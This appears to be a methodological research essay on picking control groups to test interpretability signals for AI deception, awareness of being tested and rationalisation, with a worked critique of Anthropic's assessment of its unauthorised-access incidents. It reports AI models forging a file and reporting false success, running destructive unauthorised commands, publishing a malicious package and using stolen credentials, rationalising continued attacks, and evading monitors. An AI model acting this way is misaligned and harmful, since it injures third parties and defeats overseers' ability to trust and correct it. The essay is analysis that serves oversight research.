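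Researchers also use popular logs to build detectors. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that HERALD's training data and one of its test sets draw on WildChat, so they retested it on the 412 prompts that least resembled the training data. The best version's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 98.4 to 95.7. Two competing detectors fell by 1.6 and 2.7 points, so these prompts may be harder. Mohammad and Bayazıt claim that HERALD kept a lead of about 2.5 to 3 points over its competitors, but by their own figures the lead was 0.9 points, and the Llama version was behind.

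Deployment traffic, which consists of real sessions with the model, is the right corpus for estimating how many alarms a monitor would raise and what share of them would be correct. It is less suitable for explaining the credentials episode, because few ordinary sessions involve missing credentials or process memory.

To judge whether the security feature's firing shows that the model recognised a boundary, the investigator needs to compare the episode with harmless work in the same domain, such as sessions in which a programmer asked the model to find out why a process had crashed and the model used the same low-level tools with permission. If the feature fired in most of these sessions too, its firing in the episode would be very weak evidence that the model recognised a boundary.

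Some harmless requests look dangerous. XSTest, a set of prompts for finding models that refuse too much, includes 250 safe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench has 80,000 such prompts, mostly written by a language model. These prompts show whether a signal responds to alarming words. HERALD's developers say it recognises the vast majority of the safe XSTest prompts as safe, but for this set they publish only F1 scores, which also depend on how many harmful prompts it catches. On OLMo2-7B, another small open model, HERALD's F1 score on XSTest was 95.8 after training on one collection and 87.3 after training on another. The lower score could come from more false alarms or more missed harmful prompts.

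The closest comparison is with harmless reruns of the incident, which in this case are those where the model again reported that it had no credentials and stopped. This comparison tests whether the signal separates harmful from harmless outcomes in the same situation.

### Easy controls

Medical researchers recognised the danger of easy controls by 1978, when David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why many diagnostic tests had looked excellent at first and then disappointed doctors. One reason was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of people. A test can easily separate patients with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers, but a doctor needs it to separate early cancer from other illnesses with similar symptoms. Epidemiologists now call the resulting error spectrum bias. One of Ransohoff and Feinstein's two examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood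 test that had seemed very promising for detecting bowel cancer.

Several teams have tested the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), from the evaluation company Apollo Research, against easy and harder controls. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main version was trained. Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it simple factual statements as its own words. They trained the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left the last five tokens of each response out of the training so that the probe would not simply learn whether the statement was true.

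Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. Their first control was ordinary chat data unrelated to deception, which they used to set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of the responses. At that threshold it flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses, a likelihood ratio of at least 95. Their second control was a set of honest responses. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the best type of probe separated deceptive responses from honest ones about as well as from the unrelated chat data, so the good result did not depend entirely on an easy control.

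Honest responses can be chosen to be harder to distinguish from deceptive ones, though. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected honest texts that shared surface features with deceptive ones, and two of the probes often wrongly flagged them as deceptive. The researchers suspect that such probes respond to features such as villainous characters, role-play, negative sentiment and talk of high stakes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes may detect the topic of deception. Natarajan and colleagues also cite later work in which the probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

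Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe for Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, and tested it on ten datasets that each contained honest and deceptive responses. Its average AUC was 0.69, but the results varied enormously:

| Test | AUC of the standard probe |
|---|---|
| A game in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 |
| Lies under pressure about facts the model knows | 0.374 |

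An AUC of 0.374 means that honest responses usually scored higher than lies. Model size may explain some of the weak results, and both the deceptive and the honest cases differ between datasets. Given these results, it is still unsafe to assume that a likelihood ratio measured on one dataset applies to an incident of another kind.

When the researchers trained a separate probe on each dataset and tested it on held-out examples from the same dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But such a probe can use any consistent difference between the honest and deceptive examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. To show this, its researchers collected 50 negative examples that a probe had wrongly accepted, trained a second probe to find more like them, and compared the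 two probes. Investigators could similarly collect and read the controls on which their signal is strongest.

The choice of controls affects a probe's training as well as its testing, because training also needs negative examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes on role-play data and treats their training data as the main difference between them. Some probes presented as deception detectors had in effect learned to detect false statements. Similarly, when Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings, the choice of honest and deceptive instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%.

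Spectrum bias can also come from the harmful cases. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector separately on lies that a model told on instruction and lies it told spontaneously. The detector distinguished the instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but barely distinguished the spontaneous ones. The spontaneous lies might have come from unusually difficult scenarios, so the researchers also calculated how often a lie scored higher than a truthful response to the same example. The gap in detection remained. An incident firing rate measured on instructed lies could therefore be far too high for a model that conceals something without being told to.

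A behavioural experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows what a harder control can reveal. Researchers have reported that models trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad advice, start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a small model on harmless but odd data. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent responses counted as misaligned, compared with 4.5% after training on scatological material. Researchers who compared a harmfully trained model only with the untrained original would attribute this part of the effect to the harmful content.

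### Activity before destructive actions

Anthropic made a much closer comparison for Mythos Preview. It studied hard-to-reverse operations that the user had not authorised, such as overwriting another developer's branch or changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. It reran internal Claude Code transcripts, starting just before a real action of this kind. The experiments used an earlier version of the model in which this behaviour was more pronounced.

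Anthropic compared the turns immediately before a destructive command with control turns from otherwise similar transcripts, after which the model stopped to think and did nothing harmful. On average, vectors for positive emotions were more active before the destructive commands, while vectors for negative emotions and persona vectors related to rigour were less active. In the steering tests, the rigour-related vectors included "perfectionist" and "cautious".

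The close match makes this result more informative than a comparison with all Claude Code sessions would have been. Destructive actions often follow an obstacle, and ordinary sessions contain fewer obstacles, so a broad comparison might have found high frustration before destructive actions just because something had gone wrong. Here something had presumably gone wrong in both groups, yet the negative emotions were weaker before the destructive commands.

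But the two groups differ in whether the model acted as well as in whether it did harm, since one ended in a destructive command and the other in a harmless pause for thought. The vectors may therefore reflect whether the model is about to act or to deliberate. Anthropic's steering experiments make this quite plausible, because the vectors that made the model deliberate more also made it less destructive. A third group, in which the model went straight to a harmless command, would help separate the two explanations. If positive emotions were just as strong there, they would be a sign of acting quickly rather than of destructive action in particular.

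Anthropic reports the results as average differences with 95% confidence intervals and gives no firing rates in the text. A well-established average difference can still be weak evidence about a single incident. Suppose a vector's strength follows a bell curve in both groups and is, on average, half a standard deviation higher before destructive actions. With enough transcripts, the margin of error on that difference could be tiny. The AUC would still be only 0.64, and an incident scoring one standard deviation above the harmless average would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

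### Evaluation awareness in tests and in real use

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both a broad control and a matched one for the same signal. They wanted to know whether an NLA could detect that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested when it didn't say so. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls. The NLA generated a description of the activation at each token, and a language model judged whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as positive if at least one of its descriptions did.

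They applied this procedure to seven alignment tests, nine capability tests and three kinds of real traffic: internal Claude Code use; a random selection of conversations and developer requests from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data; and traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The flagged traffic is a useful hard control because alignment tests are often full of threats and crimes, and the NLA might mention tests whenever a conversation involves such subjects.

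Rates were low on the real traffic. The 4% rate for Claude Code came from the two conversations about designing evaluations and served as the approximate noise floor. The signal exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. The model said so more than 5% of the time on only one test, a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer.

A noise floor based on two firings is too uncertain to support a 5% cut-off. The exact confidence interval for 2 firings in 50 transcripts reaches 14%, so a test with a rate of 8% might not differ from Claude Code use. With 20 firings in 500 transcripts, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 2.5% to 6%.

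The rate is also very sensitive to mistakes, because one description in 50 is enough for a transcript to fire. If the judging model wrongly accepted one description in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, about 5% of harmless transcripts would fire. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97%, but 186 is too few to rule out such a rare error.

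The rule can also miss awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand rarely included the short passage where the model mentioned being tested. A difference in length between tests and real traffic could therefore affect the comparison in either direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare conditions, not as the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

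For their matched control, they had Claude rewrite the user's prompts in 11 tests to look more realistic, while keeping the task and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) the same. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the laboratory and wanted help identifying it. The awareness signal was equal or lower on all 11 rewritten tests, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

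This rules out the chemistry as the reason the NLA mentions tests. The NLA could still be responding to the format of an exam question, because rewriting removes that format and also makes the model less likely to suspect a test. The researchers had tried to address this in the judge's instructions, and they describe distinguishing a mention of a test from a description of a task's format as the main difficulty.

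### Controls that match too closely

A broad control can leave too many differences between the groups, but a very close one can remove the difference the investigator is looking for. Epidemiologists call this over-matching. If they studied whether smoking causes lung cancer and matched each patient with a person without cancer whose lungs were equally tarred, they would find little difference in smoking between the two groups, because tar is part of how smoking causes cancer.

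Suppose a signal fires in 95% of cases where a model has noticed that a rule applies and in 5% of cases where it has not. The model notices the rule in every knowing breach and in 20% of harmless sessions of the same kind. The signal therefore fires in 95% of knowing breaches and 23% of harmless sessions, a ratio of 4.1. If the investigator compares the breaches only with harmless sessions in which the model's written reasoning mentions the rule, the signal fires in 95% of both groups and the ratio is 1. She might conclude that the signal is worthless, although it is a good indicator of whether the model noticed the rule.

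The strict control is a mistake if the dispute is over whether the model knew about the rule, because the matching removes the difference she needs to see. If everybody agrees that the model knew, and she wants to find out whether the signal distinguishes breaking a rule from obeying it, the strict control is the right one.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a looser match. Its benchmark contains 477 everyday computer tasks that put the model under pressure, for example with a corrupted file, a limit on searches or a notice threatening its future use. Each task also has a version with the same goal and no added pressure. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of the pressure, but a signal that responds to threatening notices would appear whenever the model reads one, even when it reports honestly.

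To study deception itself, an investigator would also want honest and deceptive runs of the same task, done under pressure. In one task, the model had to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One model told the user about the problem. Another created a text file, gave it the original filename, forwarded it and reported that it had sent the printable label.

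Zhang and colleagues also tested deception probes on these transcripts, with a threshold based on neutral turns. The probes detected 56.8% of deceptive cases at a 2% false alarm rate, and 18.9% at 1%. The likelihood ratios are about 28 and 19, so the stricter threshold lost two-thirds of the detections and did not make a positive result stronger evidence of deception. The false alarm rate on neutral turns also doesn't show how often the probes fire when a model is under pressure and tells the truth.

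### Undetected harm among the controls

A control corpus may contain harmful sessions that nobody noticed, which make a good signal look weaker than it is. Suppose a signal fires in 90% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones, a ratio of 900. If 1% of the control corpus is actually harmful, the signal will fire in about 1% of that corpus, and the measured ratio will be only about 90.

Undetected cover-ups should rarely matter in a random sample of traffic. Monitoring found cover-ups in fewer than one transcript in a million. Even if it missed 99 of every 100, the missed ones would add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the benign firing rate. Matched controls are more likely to contain undetected harmful behavior because the investigator deliberately selects situations like the one that led to the incident. If she collects sessions in which a model hit a permission error and spent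 a long time looking for a way around it, undetected workarounds may be fairly common among them.

She also cannot assume that a successful task was harmless. In the return label example, the model that sent the false file received the higher score for completing the task. A corpus of high-scoring sessions would have included that session.

To remove harmful transcripts from the controls, the investigator should have readers check both the controls on which the signal fired and a random sample of those on which it did not, without telling them which are which. Checking only the controls on which the signal fired biases the result in the signal's favour. Readers will reclassify some borderline cases as harmful, which lowers the benign firing rate, while similar cases on which the signal did not fire remain in the corpus. Ransohoff and Feinstein named this as their second source of error. In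 medical testing, the people who decide whether a patient has the disease should not know the test result.

Even careful readers may be unable to tell whether a response is deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need, because calling a response deceptive involves a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. They discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to deceive the monitor, or it might only have learned a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. Smith and colleagues lean towards the habit, but say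 that further investigation would be needed to tell.

They also doubt that a model playing a deceptive character is deceiving anyone, and point out that a prompt may change what a model believes, in which case a false statement can be honest. Published labels also have simpler faults. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of test scenarios whose labels reportedly agreed with human judgement 97.1% of the time, and found that 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether the model was being deceptive.

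An investigator can calculate the benign firing rate with and without the ambiguous controls. Suppose a signal fires in 10 of 1,000 controls, and readers cannot decide whether eight of those ten are harmless. The rate is 1% with the eight and 0.2% without them. If her conclusion changes between those two figures, the labels are too poor to support it. The second calculation should also leave out ambiguous controls in which the signal did not fire, though this would hardly change the rate here unless there were hundreds of them.

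### Versions, prompts and access

The controls and the incident should come from the same version of the model, as one of Anthropic's results illustrates. The company had Mythos Preview and its base model, the version before the later stages of training, process the same texts. Emotion vectors were mostly similar in the two, but persona vectors related to rigour were more active in the trained model. If an incident involved an early version and the controls came from the final one, the early version could seem careless in the incident only because it scored lower on those vectors in ordinary use too.

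Some signals change less than others with further training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* used a probe on an original model's activations to judge responses from a version trained further. Retraining the probe on the newer version's activations did not meaningfully change how much deception went undetected at either of the two model sizes tested. An investigator can run a similar check by measuring the signal in both versions on the same few hundred transcripts.

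System prompts and tools also need to match. A coding agent whose standing instructions include a page of security rules may represent rules and violations in every session. The investigator could rerun harmless requests from old logs on the model version involved in the incident, with the same system prompt and tools. The model will not always give the same answers, so somebody has to check that the new sessions are still harmless. The investigator could instead feed the model the old transcripts unchanged, but then it would process words that it might not have written itself.

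Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from frontier models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations they could access. This can show whether a second model's activations are useful for monitoring the first, but not what was active in the original model when it deceived the user.

The best controls are usually private because real coding sessions contain company secrets and personal information that developers cannot freely share with outside researchers. Even Anthropic's random sample of user traffic for the NLA study included only users who had agreed to let the company train on their data. They may use the model for different work than, for example, a bank that refused. Outsiders can measure firing rates on public chat logs, but only for models whose activations they can read. For a closed model, the developer could apply thresholds chosen by an outside researcher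 to private sessions and release only the counts, ideally with an auditor who can read a sample of the sessions.

### The relevant population in forensic science

Forensic scientists have argued for decades about which people a trace should be compared with, a group they call the relevant population. When DNA evidence was new, American laboratories estimated how common a profile was in broad groups such as "Caucasian". In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl objected that frequencies could differ between the smaller populations within each group. Other geneticists replied that the differences were too small to matter much. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that experts calculate the frequency for every group a possible suspect might belong to if the race of the person who left the trace was unknown.

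In a criminal case, the right comparison group for a trace is the people who could have left it if the defendant did not, so the defendant's own background does not determine the group. Likewise, the fact that an incident happened in a coding tool does not make ordinary sessions with that tool the right comparison.

In forensic voice comparison, the police send a recording to a laboratory only if the suspect already sounds rather like the offender. Geoffrey Morrison and colleagues argued in 2012 that the comparison group should therefore contain speakers whose voices a police officer would have thought similar enough to send. Investigators of AI incidents also tend to examine transcripts that a monitor has flagged, so harmless transcripts flagged by the same monitor are a reasonable control. An investigator who uses them must not count the flag again as separate evidence of harm.

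A narrow population may contain only a few dozen suitable cases, and each extra restriction gives the investigator another chance to steer the result toward the answer she prefers. A broad corpus is easier to define and sample, and harder to manipulate, but comparing against it may not address the question of interest.

### Deriving the corpus from the rival explanation

The investigator can avoid much of this argument by writing down the rival explanation first, then collecting harmless cases in which it is true. For the security feature in the credentials episode, different rivals lead to different corpora:

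| Rival explanation for the firing | Harmless cases to collect |
|---|---|
| The feature fires in many coding sessions | Random Claude Code sessions |
| It responds to security vocabulary | Safe requests that sound dangerous |
| It responds to tools that read process memory | Authorised debugging with the same tools |
| It responds to missing credentials | Sessions in which the model reported the problem and stopped |
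| The model thought the user had given permission | Sessions in which the user really had given permission to retrieve a token |

The last row is included because the user's remark, "But you did it before!", could have led the model to treat finding the credentials as allowed. If the feature also fires when a user has explicitly allowed this, it cannot be good evidence that the model represented its action as crossing a boundary.

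In each row, the controls should share whatever would have caused the firing under the rival explanation, and the investigator should not match on the thing in dispute. She should make these choices before measuring any rates, for the same reason that she fixes the threshold in advance.

She should then report at least one broad control and one matched control together. Suppose the security feature fires in 20 of 1,000 random coding sessions and in 45 of 60 authorised debugging sessions. Even if it fired in every incident of this kind, the likelihood ratios could not be much more than these:

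| Control | Firing rate | Exact 95% interval | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random coding sessions | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% | 50 |
| Authorised debugging | 75% | 62% to 85% | 1.3 |

Together, the two rows show that the feature is rare in the product as a whole but common when the model reads process memory, with or without permission. If she reported only the first row, readers would think the feature was strong evidence that the model knew it was doing something unsafe. A developer who saw only the second row might discard a feature that could still help pick out the few sessions worth reading.

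Sometimes no matched sessions exist, because nobody has asked the model to do the same thing legitimately. The developer can then have its staff set up such tasks and record the results, as long as the model does not recognise them as tests. Until then, the report should give the broad rate and name the rival explanation that this rate leaves untested.

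## A worked case: Anthropic's 2026 assessment of its unauthorised-access incidents

Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. An unreleased research model broke into a third party's system after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognised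 the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but another error prevented it from doing so, and it later took credentials from a third party's machine. Mythos 5 and the research model described the internet as a simulation, but whether they believed this is disputed.

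Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed between July and September. Its first report, on 30 July, said that the models had acted under a false belief, and it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. A month later, in a post quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic acknowledged that the models might have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep that belief. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

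The answer has practical consequences for monitoring. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

There are at least three explanations for the models' statements. A model may have made an honest mistake, believing in the simulation after weighing the evidence reasonably. It may have had a biased belief, which it held sincerely but reached by discounting inconvenient evidence. Or it may have had unspoken doubts, so that its internal activity represented the internet as possibly real while its written reasoning called it simulated. Anthropic's main evidence of bias comes from the models' words and actions, and it used two interpretability tools to look for a mismatch between those words and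 the internal activity. It reports four numerical findings:

| Internal signal | Rate | Exact 95% interval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words, Mythos 5 | 11.6% of token positions | No counts given | 8.2% in a matched control |
| "This is real", Mythos 5 | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | 14% to 24% | None given |
| Rationalisation, Mythos 5 | 103 of 2,430 answers (4.2%) | 3.5% to 5.1% | None given |
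| Rationalisation, research model | 10 of 210 answers (4.8%) | 2.3% to 8.6% | No reliable signal, in a group of unstated size |

The intervals follow from Anthropic's counts and would be wider after allowing for clustering within transcripts.

### Uncertainty words and the T-lens

The template lens, or T-lens, measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a collection of texts. To make a template for "perhaps", a researcher runs the model on the texts, records the activation just before each appearance of the word, and averages these activations. She then compares the template with an activation from the incident. A high score means the model is in a state like its usual state just before "perhaps", whether or not it goes on to write the word. The method resembles the simplest kind of linear probe, but it needs no hand-labelled examples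 because the texts already show where the word appears.

In the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic found elevated scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in the matched control. Anthropic treats the difference as a possible sign of unspoken doubt because the model had not written any hedging words at these points.

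Dividing 11.6% by 8.2% gives about 1.4. This ratio compares two kinds of sentence, not a model that has doubts with a model that has none, so it is not a likelihood ratio for unspoken doubt. Even if it were, it would raise a probability of 50% to 59% and fall below 2, where ENFSI's weakest category begins.

The result could be quite likely even if the model had no doubts. "This is a simulated payment service" is an inference, and writers use "probably" much more often in inferences than in plain reports such as "the command returned an error". A model's activations while it writes an inference may therefore resemble those that precede "probably", even if the model is certain. A control of other confident inferences, such as which operating system a server runs, would test this. Anthropic may have used something similar, but the main text of its assessment does not explain what it matched.

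Real uncertainty would also be weaker evidence than it sounds that Mythos 5 had a hidden belief that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic interrupted the model at one point and asked for the probability that its target was real, the model answered 5%. A model that is 95% sure of something might well represent the word "probably", so the T-lens may have detected only the small doubt that the model reported when asked.

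Without the counts, a reader cannot tell how precise the ratio is. Suppose each group contained 5,000 token positions, in 200 sentences of 25 tokens each. If the positions were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 1.25 to 1.60. If positions in the same sentence had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 8.2 times as large (the design effect), and the interval would run from about 1.0 to 2.0. Chance could then almost account for the difference. The evidence would be weaker still if Anthropic had tried many groups of words and reported the one that stood out. Anthropic does not explain in the main text how it chose the words.

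### Descriptions of a real environment

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them, Anthropic found that NLA descriptions of the model's activations indicated that the environment was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe and filled in a standard test card. The corresponding description was of an agent that had just confirmed that a real Stripe page had loaded.

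None of the 44 had the word "real", or any questioning of the simulation, in the surrounding text. This precaution is sensible because the NLA could otherwise just have been describing what the model wrote. But Anthropic gives no rate for comparable actions in a simulated environment. If the signal also appeared in 19% of those, it would not be evidence that the model had noticed it was on the real internet.

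The rate might be well above zero, because programmers often call something real to distinguish it from a placeholder, a decoy or an error page. Another of Anthropic's examples describes a cryptocurrency wallet as "real, funded, and completely unauthenticated". This may mean no more than that the wallet exists and contains money, and an NLA could describe a wallet in a sealed test network in the same words.

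Because the NLA started as copies of the model, it may also have been making its own inferences from the evidence. In a separate experiment, Anthropic showed new instances of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, and the instances classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. If an activation contains the details of a Stripe page, the NLA could infer from those details that the system is real, even if the model that produced the activation had not.

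The counting rule could also have a large effect. The main text does not state how many descriptions had to mention a real environment for an action to count. Suppose Anthropic read 50 descriptions per action and a single mention was enough. If one in 240 of the NLA's descriptions wrongly mentioned a real environment, and these errors were independent, 19% of actions would count by mistake.

One result from the other incident supports Anthropic's interpretation. The research model also interacted with real websites while calling them a replica, yet Anthropic found no evidence in its written reasoning of an unspoken belief that the environment was real. If NLAs described every functioning website as real, they should have done so there too. This is only a rough control, because the transcripts differ in many ways and Anthropic gives no count for the research model.

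Anthropic has the material for a much better comparison. It built a simulated version of the exercise, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, or about 93, the model seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated, which it was. Anthropic could measure the "this is real" signal on these runs with the same rules. A high rate would not prove that the signal was meaningless, because the model might have unspoken doubts in a convincing simulation too. But it would show that the signal could not be used to distinguish the real internet from a simulated one.

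### Signs of rationalisation

Anthropic also stopped the transcripts at many points, inserted a question from a human and applied NLAs to the model's answers. It looked for descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". To limit the effect of false details, it ran the NLA five times on each answer and required at least ten tokens with a rationalisation signal in at least three of the five runs. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 met this threshold.

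Anthropic points out that this result has a harmless interpretation. In these answers, the model is writing an argument that its situation is simulated, and it would probably continue the task afterwards. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may therefore just describe the text accurately. An honest model with good reasons to continue would also build a justification.

The signal's absence from 96% of the answers is also weak evidence of sincerity. Nobody has measured how often the signal appears when a model is known to be rationalising, and such a strict rule might miss most cases. Many of the 2,430 answers come from nearby points in one transcript, and Anthropic notes of a related experiment that repeated answers at the same action are highly correlated.

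For the research model, Anthropic did compare cases where the model continued its task to cases where it stopped. It asked the model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model said it would not, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Ten of those 210 answers had a stable rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in the answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and chose to stop.

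The main text does not give the number of answers in that comparison group. Setting aside the 210 leaves only 15 of the 225. If those 15 were the whole group, and rationalisation signals were just as common in it, the probability of finding none would be

(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 48%

Under that assumption, there would be an almost even chance of finding no signal in the comparison answers even if the two groups did not differ. The upper limit of the exact interval for zero out of 15 is 22%, more than four times the rate in the answers where the model continued. Anthropic would have needed about 62 comparison answers to bring the probability of finding no signal by chance below 5%. The figure rises to about 72 with Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in the count of ten signals as well. If Anthropic also drew comparison answers from other questions, this calculation would not apply, and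 the group may have been large enough.

A larger comparison group would still not rule out the harmless reading. When the model agrees to stop, its answer contains no argument for continuing, so an NLA that merely describes the text would show no justification. Such answers may also be shorter, which would make them less likely to reach ten tokens. Both explanations therefore predict few or no signals in the comparison group, so finding none does little to distinguish them.

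A more useful control would be answers in which the model argues for continuing and has good reason to. Anthropic could collect these by asking the same question during an ordinary exercise, with the model attacking the intended target on a properly sealed network. If about 5% of those answers also had a stable signal, the NLA would probably be describing arguments in general. If several hundred such answers had no stable signal, the ten signals from the incident would be much harder to dismiss.

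### Whether the evidence "weakly suggests" a mismatch

Anthropic calls its internal evidence on Mythos 5 "inconclusive" on its own, but says it weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal beliefs. This conclusion is far more careful than the one Anthropic drew in April about the two cover-ups.

"Weakly" suits the T-lens result, which has a control and shows a small difference in the expected direction. "Inconclusive" is more accurate for the NLA results for Mythos 5, because without a control rate, the ratio for the "this is real" signal could be well above 1 or exactly 1.

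Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify text, and it warns readers to be more cautious about absolute rates from a single classifier than about comparisons between conditions. Both NLA findings on Mythos 5 are absolute rates. Anthropic also considers it meaningful evidence when the T-lens and an NLA indicate similar concepts, but here the concepts were not especially similar. The T-lens responded to words like "probably", which are compatible with a model that thinks its environment is probably simulated, while the NLA output described the environment as real. The main text does not report whether the two signals appeared in the same places.

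In one passage about the research model, Anthropic makes a stronger claim. After reporting no signals in the comparison group, it concludes that the patterns "therefore suggest" that the model sometimes invented justifications after the fact, although it should in a sense have "known better". This passage omits the "weakly" used in the section's heading. The conclusion depends on a comparison group that may have been small and does not address the harmless reading.

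### Evidence from behaviour

Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the internal findings, but some of that evidence has similar problems. In the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, while new instances judged 79% of tool outputs to be real. Anthropic reports the three cases as 1% of all actions, but the transcript contains 1,881 actions, so Anthropic must have used a smaller total.

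The contrast shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but not that it did so during the incident, or that calling the environment simulated was unreasonable at every point. The new instances saw each output without the preceding context, in which the model had been told that it was in an exercise with no internet access. As Anthropic noted in July, test networks often contain realistic details, so a model with that context would reasonably need more evidence than a new instance. The new instances were also answering a direct question, whereas the original model raised the subject only unprompted.

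The experiments in which Anthropic altered the evidence are harder to dismiss. Anthropic went back to action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, edited the preceding output to make the environment look more real or more obviously simulated, and let the model continue. If the model accepted the plan because it believed the environment was simulated, it should have acted outside the test environment less often when it had more reason to doubt that belief. Evidence of a real environment raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of actions outside the test environment remained at about 45%.

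This is the kind of comparison that Henson recommended for brain imaging, one where the explanations predict different results. It counts strongly against Anthropic's original account that the model caused harm because it falsely believed the internet was simulated. However, it does not show that the belief was insincere, because a reckless model could sincerely think that its target was probably simulated and still be prepared to go ahead if it wasn't.

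When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. These reruns began partway through a transcript full of the model's own earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to continue.

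The model's answers to follow-up questions suggest that its view changed over time. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world impact. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers to a question described as a private note. The evidence was the same in both conditions, so at least some of the answers did not report a fixed belief.

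Anthropic could use these answers to check its NLA signal. It pooled 234 actions from across the transcript, covering both the early period, when the model's answers often included an admission of risk, and the long later period, when they hardly ever did. If the "this is real" signal tracks doubt that would also appear in the answers, it should be more common in the early actions. If the NLA is responding to the content of web pages, the signal should depend on what the model was looking at. A signal that stayed common throughout the later period, regardless of content, would be better evidence of doubt that no longer appeared in the answers.

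The research model, by contrast, backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs when Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognised a real company. When Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, the model backed away in every run. It never did so when the inserted statement described the environment as simulated, and it did so in 14% of runs after a neutral insertion. Statements about the environment in the model's reasoning therefore had a large effect on what it did. This fits a sincere but biased belief better than indifference, though inserted text may also influence a model simply because the next words have to be consistent with it.

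### Later investigations

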